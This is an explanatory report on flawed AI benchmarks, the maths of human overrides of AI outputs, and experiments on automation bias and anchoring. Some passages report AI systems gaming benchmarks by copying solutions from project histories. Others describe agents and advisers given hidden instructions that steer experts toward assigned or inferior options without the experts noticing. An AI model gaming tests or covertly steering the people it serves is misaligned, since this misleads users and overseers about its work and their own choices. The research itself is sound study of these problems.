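A newer model, GPT-5.2, nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that the task didn't state. Such information could raise its score by helping it match the answer key, as with the second model in the 100-question example.

OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew its endorsement later in 2026 after finding that about 30% of the tasks were flawed. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate had by then risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the flawed tasks had rejected every solution, no model could have passed more than about 70% of the tasks. Some models must therefore have passed flawed tasks, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the tests required, or because some tests were too lenient. According to The Decoder,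 the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimates how much overly strict tests lower scores. Two language models judged that 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of SWE-bench Pro tasks had such tests. On Verified, the researchers had a model loosen the tests, then regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed. Of these, 61% passed, which would raise the scores of leading systems by up to 12 percentage points. Some of these solutions may still have been wrong. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had objected to, 29% of failed solutions passed.

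Tests can also be too lenient. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a study in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that the original tests had accepted. *Veritas* (2026) found grading errors in 27 of 82 tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. The auditors confirmed each error by running an example through the real grading program. This is stronger evidence than a reviewer's opinion because anyone can repeat the check.

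### What experts improve, and whether more of them would help

Expert corrections can make a test much more accurate. On the HLE questions where Zhai and colleagues changed the problem or the answer, seven models' scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. Scores on the whole test rose by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points. Human experts made the final decisions, but the team had used language models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so some revised answers may favour what models already tend to say.

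The corrections barely changed the models' ranking on the whole test, but on the corrected questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Errors in a test may therefore matter less for comparing models overall than for judging how capable they are or comparing them on particular questions.

Detailed written criteria also help automated judges. When Aggarwal and Hu replaced the judges' full instructions with one paragraph, the judges found 72% of the known overly strict tests, down from 81%, and false alarms rose from 3% to 6%. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Developers can therefore use it to apply physicians' criteria to far more answers than physicians could grade, though physicians' agreement with one another is a modest standard.

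A larger panel reduces random errors. If individual doctors' scores vary by about 12 points, the average of nine independent scores varies by about 4 points, because 12 / √9 = 4. But if all the doctors score flattering answers 5 points too high, the average for those answers will also be 5 points too high, however many doctors take part.

Majority voting can amplify a preference that raters share. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of preferring the flattering answer, a majority of nine raters would choose it 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 would choose it 98% of the time.

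Several experts can overlook the same problem, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, where three had reviewed every task. The later audit used more reviewers, but they also had new evidence about which tasks to check, because a strong model kept failing them.

Judges can also agree more without clearly becoming more accurate. Aggarwal and Hu found that their two automated judges agreed more often when shown the original fix, but were not measurably better at identifying overly strict tests. A human panel that reads the same reference answer before judging might have the same problem.

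More diverse panels may reduce some shared preferences. Community Alignment, with annotators from five countries, showed the weakest preference for agreement of the three collections. But its questions, answers and instructions also differed from those in the other two, so annotator diversity may not be the reason.

Diversity can also help when one person knows something the others do not. In the reviews of HLE, sometimes only one expert knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept needed to confirm an answer. The reviewers could discuss that information and change their minds, whereas a vote could have overruled the only person who had it.

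## When overriding an AI output improves the decision

Better labels and test answers can make an AI system more reliable, but it will still make some errors, so many organisations ask an expert to approve or override its outputs. The expert can correct a wrong output but can also replace a correct one with an error. Whether this improves decisions overall depends on how often each happens and how accurate the system was initially.

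Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the reviewer's catch rate and f the false override rate. Correct outputs that the reviewer leaves alone make up a(1 − f) of all cases, and wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects make up (1 − a)c. Together they give the accuracy after review:

final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Without review the accuracy would be a, so review helps only if it removes more errors than it adds:

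(1 − a)c > af

Suppose a reviewer catches half of an AI's errors and wrongly changes 3% of its correct outputs. The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs from two systems.

| | 90% accurate AI | 99% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs the reviewer corrects | 50 | 5 |
| Correct outputs | 900 | 990 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer makes wrong | 27 | about 30 |
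| Accuracy after review | 92.3% | about 96.5% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but the second system makes so few errors that the reviewer has little to correct and many more correct outputs to change by mistake. At these rates, review stops helping once the AI is more than about 94% accurate. To improve on the 99% accurate system, a reviewer who caught half of its errors would have to wrongly change fewer than about one in 200 correct outputs. Even a reviewer who caught every error would lower accuracy if they wrongly changed more than about 1% of the correct outputs.

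Equivalently, review raises accuracy if more than half of the overrides are right, leaving aside changes from one wrong answer to another. In the example, 50 of 77 overrides are right with the first system, but only 5 of about 35 with the second. In practice, the two rates would probably change as a system improved. A reviewer might override a more reliable system less often, which would lower both rates, or find its remaining errors harder to spot.

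### When some errors cost more than others

Accuracy counts every error equally, but a missed illness usually does more harm than an unnecessary test. If an AI error costs L and an error that the reviewer adds costs M, review reduces the total harm when

(1 − a)c × L > af × M

Suppose the errors of the 99% accurate system are all missed illnesses, and the reviewer's false overrides all send healthy patients for a test. Per 1,000 patients, review prevents five missed illnesses and causes about 30 unnecessary tests. Review is then worthwhile if a missed illness is more than about six times as bad as an unnecessary test, even though accuracy falls.

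The reverse can happen with the 90% accurate system. If its errors are all unnecessary tests and the errors the reviewer introduces are all missed illnesses, review prevents 50 unnecessary tests and causes 27 missed illnesses. Accuracy rises to 92.3%, but if a missed illness is ten times as bad as an unnecessary test, the reviewer does more than five times as much harm as good. A full comparison would also include the cost of the reviewer's time.

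### What pooled experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are highly relevant to overriding.

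Hedges' g measures the difference between two averages, roughly in standard deviations. On average across 370 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Results varied widely between kinds of experiment.

| Experiments | Combination against the better of human or AI |
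|---|---|
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |

The gain for creating content is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, though it differs by a statistically significant amount from the loss on decisions. The relative skill of the human and the AI mattered more than the type of task. An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, described in the meta-analysis, illustrates this well because the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy were the same for each task.

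| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

By the override formula, participants who raised accuracy from 73% to 90% on the bird images must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 images, a catch rate of at least 63%. On the hotel reviews, they must have made at least four of the 73 correct outputs wrong, plus one more for every error they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain both results, but the experiment did not test it directly.

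It is a demanding standard to require that a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. An organisation may not know in advance which is better, and legal or safety requirements may rule out using the AI alone. In either case, the improvement over people alone is the more relevant result. Where full automation is an option, however, these experiments give little reason to assume that adding a person to a stronger AI will make its decisions more accurate.

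The result may also depend on how researchers ran the experiments. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022–23, although an effect is harder to detect in a smaller set of studies. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only ten papers included conditions where participants learned the correct answer after each case.

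Results tended to be better with such feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its outputs. With explanations but no feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31), while with both it tended to do better (g = 0.30). No study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. Still, a reviewer who never finds out which overrides were right plausibly has little chance to improve.

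Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered only generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and used AI agents to find and analyse the experiments. The agents extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35).

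The two syntheses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern is not limited to older systems. The newer synthesis could contain extraction errors, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. It also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had little evidence on this because only three of its experiments had fixed such a division in advance.

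### Radiologists with a more accurate AI

Many of the pooled experiments used students or paid online participants, who may be worse reviewers than professionals. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist read some cases with only the X-ray, some with the X-ray and an AI's predictions, some with the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, and some with all three.

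The AI was CheXpert, a model from 2019 that estimates the probability of each finding from the X-ray alone. Its AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists, who could themselves have been wrong about a patient.

Most of the radiologists would have become more accurate if they had copied the AI's predictions. Seeing those predictions reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but it did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. They made the radiologists less accurate when the AI's estimate was in the middle of the scale, or when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent.

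Agarwal and colleagues find that radiologists made two mistakes that fit this pattern. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated it as independent evidence even though both were based on the same image. Underweighting the AI would only have reduced its benefit, but counting the same evidence twice can make a decision worse.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, so the odds are 1 to 9, and that a faint shadow on the X-ray triples the odds. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the odds at 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If the AI's estimate is based only on the same shadow, it will also be 25%, and the radiologist's estimate should stay there. But a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as new evidence might triple the odds again, reach 50% and order a follow-up that the patient does not need.

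Paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference, and the main results held under several other definitions of a correct diagnosis. But the AI is old, and the main analysis covers only two broad categories of finding. A newer model might be easier to use well, for example if it gave high-confidence predictions more often. However, a more accurate model would leave radiologists fewer errors to correct.

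People can also lose accuracy by trusting themselves too much when the AI is confident. In another experiment, fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. Moehring told Krass (2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*) that when the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone. Moehring attributed this mainly to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information. For radiologists, the larger problem was giving too little weight to the AI.

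### A division of labour in breast screening

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI instead used AI scores to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each one. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the image. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports, and radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

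*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

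| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and it succeeded. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction, but the difference could easily be due to chance, because the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

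The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant but may overstate the benefit to patients. According to ecancer, AI-supported screening found 338 cancers and standard screening found 262, in groups of almost equal size. That is 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. A later screening might have found some of the extra cancers anyway, and others might never have caused symptoms. Finding either kind raises the measured sensitivity, but finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms does not help the patient.

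Even if the AI prevented no interval cancers, matching double reading with 44% less reading is a substantial benefit. The arrangement may work partly because the AI and radiologists tend to miss different cancers. *Performance across different versions* analyzed past mammograms and found that the newer of two versions of one AI model gave its highest score to 44.5% of interval cancers, all of which the original screening had missed. That version did not give its highest score to 6.5% of the cancers found at screening, so a system that acted only on that score, without radiologists, would have missed them.

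MASAI compared two ways of organising radiologists' work and had no AI-only group, so it cannot show how often radiologists were right to override the AI, or whether the AI would have done better alone. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine. Programmes elsewhere have reported similar gains, but without randomly assigning women. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings after AI was introduced, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

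### When workers notice a wrong score

Some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch an AI's failures in real decisions comes from child-welfare workers, who take calls about possible abuse or neglect and use a risk score to help decide whether to investigate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2020 study of these workers by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova. The workers were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the displayed score was an incorrect estimate of the risk, even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

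The workers could therefore tell some wrong scores from correct ones, but this alone does not guarantee better decisions. Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time, and workers override 30% of its wrong recommendations and 10% of its correct ones. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, even though workers are three times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. Because the algorithm makes four correct recommendations for every wrong one, they would have to be more than four times as likely for their overrides to improve accuracy.

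Reviewers do not always focus on the worst outputs. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment at a selective university in the United States during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two models on slightly different sets of past decisions to predict each applicant's chance of admission. The models were about equally accurate overall, but their scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

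Among applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. This difference of 0.42 percentage points could be due to chance. The experiment rules out an effect much larger than one percentage point, but a one-point effect is still possible and would increase admissions by a quarter, because the university admits so few applicants.

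The result is reassuring for applicants who might otherwise have lost a place because of an arbitrary choice between models. But it does not show that the officers caught errors. They may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have used it but discounted small differences, and the experiment does not show which. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, with no cut-off for admission. A score with a firm recommendation might have had more influence.

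The officers' catch rate cannot be calculated because there is no agreed standard for whom a university should admit. The models predicted what officers had decided in earlier years, so an officer who departed from a score might have been correcting an old mistake or making a new one.

### Whom overrides favour

Overrides can raise average accuracy while making decisions worse for one group, or shift errors from one group to another without changing accuracy. In Kentucky, judges received a bail recommendation based on each defendant's risk score. According to Lee and colleagues, a 2019 study by Albright found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which widened racial differences in who stayed in jail before trial.

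Workers' discretion reduced the racial gap in child-welfare investigations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Lee and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The algorithm would have produced a gap of 20% between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation, and the workers reduced it to 9%.

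Workers could have narrowed the gap by sparing families unnecessary investigations or by overlooking children in danger, so a smaller gap does not prove that their decisions improved. Telling which happened would require evidence about what later happened to the children. Similarly, harsher bail conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants in Kentucky are a serious concern, but Lee and colleagues do not report in their summary how the overrides affected the accuracy of the judges' decisions.

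People sometimes override a score because they are pursuing a different goal. In Virginia, judges used risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. Stevenson and Doleac found that higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient towards young defendants despite high scores. Youth predicts further offending, but many people also consider it a reason for a lighter sentence. A judge who overrides the score for that reason may still agree with its prediction. The tool did not bring the public safety gains its designers had expected, and judges used the scores less over time.

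Who benefits can also depend on where reviewers think an output came from. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI, then measured how far the teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

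| Version | Distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh: 5 instead of 8 | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Lenient: 5 instead of 2 | 1.94 points | 1.82 points |

Goulas and colleagues report that the error left in the harsh version was 22% larger with the AI label than with the colleague label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as their subject, county and experience, they estimated that the AI label added 0.302 points to the error, which is 22% of the unadjusted average of 1.386 points with the colleague label. The 22% refers to the size of the error, not the share of teachers who accepted the low mark. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.2 points, or about 14%. Such adjustments would normally change the estimate little, because the researchers assigned the labels at random, so the gap between 14% and 22%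 makes the size of the effect less certain than the reported figure suggests.

In the lenient version, the label made no clear difference. That estimate is so imprecise that the effect could be as large as in the harsh version. But in a combined analysis of both versions, the label's effect did depend on the direction of the error.

Whether the marks were labelled as an AI's or a colleague's, teachers corrected those that were too low more fully than those that were too high, which favoured students. The AI label reduced this advantage for students whose work deserved a higher mark. The researchers suggest that teachers saw a harsh AI as competent, but teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, so the reason for the label's effect remains unclear.

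### What the reviewer knows and the model does not

The teachers had all the information they needed to find the fair mark, yet on average they left almost half of the error or more uncorrected. In real grading, a teacher may also know things that an AI does not. When asked for comments, some of the teachers mentioned students who had been ill, had learning difficulties or had missed lessons because a teacher was absent. Such knowledge gives a reviewer a reason to override an output that looks correct based on the information the AI had.

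Advisers at Georgia State University appear to have used such knowledge, much like the doctors who objected to the asthma rule. In the university's advising programme, an algorithm helped to identify students for support. In a 2025 study cited by Lee and colleagues, Schechtman and colleagues estimated that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on circumstances the algorithm did not take into account.

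In the radiology experiment, seeing the patient's clinical history brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the panel's diagnoses on average, whereas seeing the AI's predictions brought no clear improvement. The panel had also seen the history, so the test favored radiologists who had seen it too. But the history is also relevant to the diagnosis itself. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a cloudy area on an X-ray is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough. Without a cough, the area is more likely to be blood, which makes cancer more likely.

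The researchers also estimated the best accuracy that could be achieved by combining the AI's predictions with the radiologists' own estimates. The AUC would rise from 0.85 for the AI alone to 0.88, enough to outperform 86% of the radiologists instead of 78%. The radiologists could therefore add a little to the AI's accuracy, but in practice they did not achieve this gain. Having the clinical history did not make the AI's predictions more useful to them. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own estimates better, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone.

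Extra information does not improve a decision if the reviewer uses it badly. Kentucky's judges presumably knew things about each defendant that the risk score left out, yet their overrides fell more heavily on Black defendants. Reviewers also need a way to tell when a fact should change the decision, and by how much.

A reviewer who overrides only for specific reasons may catch fewer errors but leave the final decisions more accurate. With the 99% accurate system, the reviewer in the first example corrected five errors per 1,000 outputs but added about 30. Suppose the same reviewer overrode only because of facts the model did not have, and changed four of the 1,000 outputs, three of them rightly. Accuracy would rise from 99% to 99.2%, although the share of errors caught would fall from 50% to 30%.

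This suggests that reviewers should ask whether the AI's output already reflects their reason for overriding it. If a radiologist wants to override a chest X-ray prediction because of a faint shadow, the prediction probably already reflects the shadow. If the reason is that the patient has no cough, a prediction based only on the X-ray could not have accounted for that.

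## Why expert reviewers accept wrong outputs

A radiologist who knows that a patient has no cough can correct an AI's diagnosis of pneumonia, but only after suspecting that the diagnosis is wrong. Many wrong outputs never raise that suspicion. Suppose an AI misdiagnoses a patient from blood tests. One doctor approves the diagnosis without opening the test results. Another reads it before the results, and so pays most attention to the values that fit it. A junior doctor studies every value with an open mind but does not know that one of them rules out the diagnosis.

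All three doctors sign the same wrong diagnosis, so their signatures do not show what went wrong. To find out, the hospital would have to know whether each doctor opened the results and what each would have said without the AI. In simplified form, a reviewer's catch rate is a product:

catch rate = L × K × H

L is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer examines properly. K is the share of those that the reviewer knows enough to recognise as wrong unaided. H is the share of those that the reviewer still judges wrong after seeing the AI's answer. If L is 80%, K is 70% and H is 75%, the reviewer catches 42% of the errors. Removing the AI's influence would raise this to 56%, and also making the reviewer examine every output properly would raise it to 70%. After that, only more knowledge or better information would help.

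### Outputs that nobody examines

Automation bias can lead to errors of omission or commission, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin explain in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). A writer makes an error of omission by leaving in "form" instead of "from" because the spelling checker did not underline it, and an error of commission by accepting a wrong correction from the checker.

In a 2013 study, fifty professional readers interpreted mammograms with and without cancer-detection software. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. They may have made errors of omission by searching less thoroughly in areas the software had not marked. But this result comes from only six readers, and the software was much older than the AI in the Swedish screening trial, where sensitivity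 rose.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while working with the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company uses to assess job applicants. Participants who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise more often split the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and they finished less of the test.

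The participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts, who would have made more mistakes anyway, may have delegated more. Still, the trade-off is a problem for any employer who measures only how much work people finish, because the people who check least will look the most productive.

Reviewers also have less reason to check the outputs of a reliable system. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding by Lyell and Coiera (2016) that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If an output takes ten minutes to check and 99% of outputs are correct, even a reviewer who catches every error spends an average of more than 16 hours on each one found. Skipping some checks may feel sensible, and on most days nothing goes wrong.

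The Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Comment* summarises an argument that clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. Telling reviewers to be careful does not give them that time. A doctor who lacks authority or a way to intervene can notice an error and still have to let it through.

### An agent that argued for one side

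According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people often assume that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the important decisions. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the company's researchers Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the estimation of effects from data, to analyse a dataset with Claude Code (using Claude Opus 4.8), an AI agent that writes and runs programs.

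The practitioners worked for an invented farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. The board considered the service worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not said how to measure productivity. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the list of decisions the analysts had to make.

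| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences | Adjusted levels |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by production |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | Discontinue it |

Difference-in-differences compares how much productivity changed over time on the enrolled farms and on the others. The alternative compares the two groups' productivity directly and adjusts for other differences between them. A competent analyst could defend either option for each decision.

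A separate coin flip for each analyst and decision determined which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, says a hidden instruction told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted the option. None of the analysts suspected that the agent had this instruction.

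On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have chosen it about 50% of the time, because coin flips decided which option the agent favoured. On the study's main measure, analysts chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. This matches the difference between the 86% of choices that followed the agent and the 14% that didn't.

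KIberblick reports that on 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, so it often had no existing opinion to overcome. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

Experience did not clearly protect the analysts. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect. But the trial had only 50 analysts, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between novices and veterans.

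Anchoring is the pull of the first answer a person hears. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. In a 1980s experiment recounted in The Transmitter, estate agents and students assessed homes after seeing listing prices that the researchers had manipulated. The prices influenced the agents as strongly as the students, but the students admitted this while the agents largely denied it. Anchoring may also explain why the Greek teachers left so much of the wrong mark uncorrected, even though they could easily work out the fair one.

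The analysts in Anthropic's trial also gave incomplete accounts of their decisions. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The analysts may still have known that the agent influenced them. People justifying a choice normally give their reasons and may see no need to say who suggested them. The analysts also recalled most of their decisions accurately. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they went along with it without being persuaded. Either way, a manager who read the justifications could not have told which choices the agent had determined.

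### What the agent's influence did to the recommendation

The agent had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it, but this result is inconclusive because chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time if the agent had no effect (p = 0.069). Each analyst made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation, so the trial had less data on recommendations.

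The agent may have influenced the recommendation mostly through the earlier decisions. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers used only the four coin flips to predict whether an analyst would recommend extending or discontinuing the service. Their predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

The board's threshold shows how this could happen. Each analytical choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), another Chinese report. Suppose the service appears to raise yield per hectare by 6% but yield per unit of cost by only 1%. An analyst who has accepted one of these measures has nearly settled the recommendation before discussing it. A supervisor who reviewed only the recommendation would find that it followed from the estimate.

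The trial deliberately amplified the agent's preferences, so the 86% does not measure the usual influence of an AI agent. An ordinary agent might present both options or argue less firmly. The trial also used only one task and artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, which hardly matters for a result as large as 86% but is another reason for caution about the borderline results.

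Agents favor some options even without such an instruction. KIberblick reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it had no assigned side. Two analysts who consult the same agent may therefore agree because of its defaults, so a second analyst who uses the same agent is a weaker check than one who uses none. If each analyst follows the default 86% of the time and neither has any other preference, they will make the same choice in 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of decisions, compared with 50% if they tossed coins.

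Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not an error, and none of this means that the agent made the analyses worse. IT之家 reports that 6% of the analyses with AI and 55% of those without it had serious flaws in method or code, and that the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes with AI.

That comparison was not randomised. According to 新智元, 11 analysts chose to work without AI, so the 55% is probably six people. The gap is too large to be chance, but people who decline to use an AI agent may differ in skill or effort. Even so, an agent that writes sound code could plausibly prevent many mistakes while also making choices that the analyst was supposed to make.

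People can also follow an AI towards a clearly worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option. They shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional decisions. Most participants still called these advisers helpful. The participants were not reviewing work in their own profession, but unlike Anthropic's trial, the experiment included an option that the researchers had designed to be best.

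### Judging first, and hearing both sides

Reviewers might counter anchoring by writing down their own answer before they see the AI's. KIberblick recommends this to people who work with agents, and Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first.

However, people who form an opinion before consulting an AI sometimes change it afterward. In Anthropic's trial, as KIberblick reports, analysts who had already taken a side gave it up more than half the time when the agent disagreed. Participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment also rated their options before consulting the AI, and their preferences still shifted. Neither experiment compared people who judged first with people who did not, so judging first may still weaken the AI's influence.

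A reviewer's first answer helps only if it is right and the reviewer keeps it. Suppose a doctor is right in half of the cases the AI gets wrong, but gives up a right answer 60% of the time when the AI disagrees. Anthropic's analysts switched sides at that rate. The doctor would catch only 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the AI's errors. Recording the first answer could still be worthwhile, because it would show the hospital how often its doctors abandon a correct diagnosis.

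Anthropic's researchers also suggest that an agent should give the best argument for each option. *Confirmation bias* reports a 2025 study of a similar idea. In the study, 192 people recruited online were given difficult questions on subjects most people don't know about, each with two possible answers. They could discuss each question with GPT-4, a 2023 language model that was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers.

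Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. A good argument for the wrong answer can mislead someone who would otherwise have accepted the right one. The model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so losing one percentage point of accuracy on its correct answers would cancel a gain of three points on its wrong ones. The method may be more useful where the AI is often wrong, or where, as in the farming task, neither option is wrong and people need to know they have a choice.

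For choices of that kind, analysts can also test how much each one affects the conclusions. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain how its conclusions might change under the alternatives. Four decisions with two options each make 16 possible analyses, and an agent could run all of them quickly. If 15 lead to the same recommendation, the agent's preferences hardly matter, but the board should know if the analyses split eight and eight.

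### Errors that survive a careful check

Reviewers sometimes miss errors even after examining an output and looking for evidence against it. In the other study in *Confirmation bias*, people read long answers written by GPT-4, then researched them online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, and the guidance gave no overall advantage.

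These participants were not experts in the subjects. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms those may feel reassured without testing the false one. An expert has a better idea of which statement to test. But an expert who asks the same AI how to check its answer may get advice with the same flaw.

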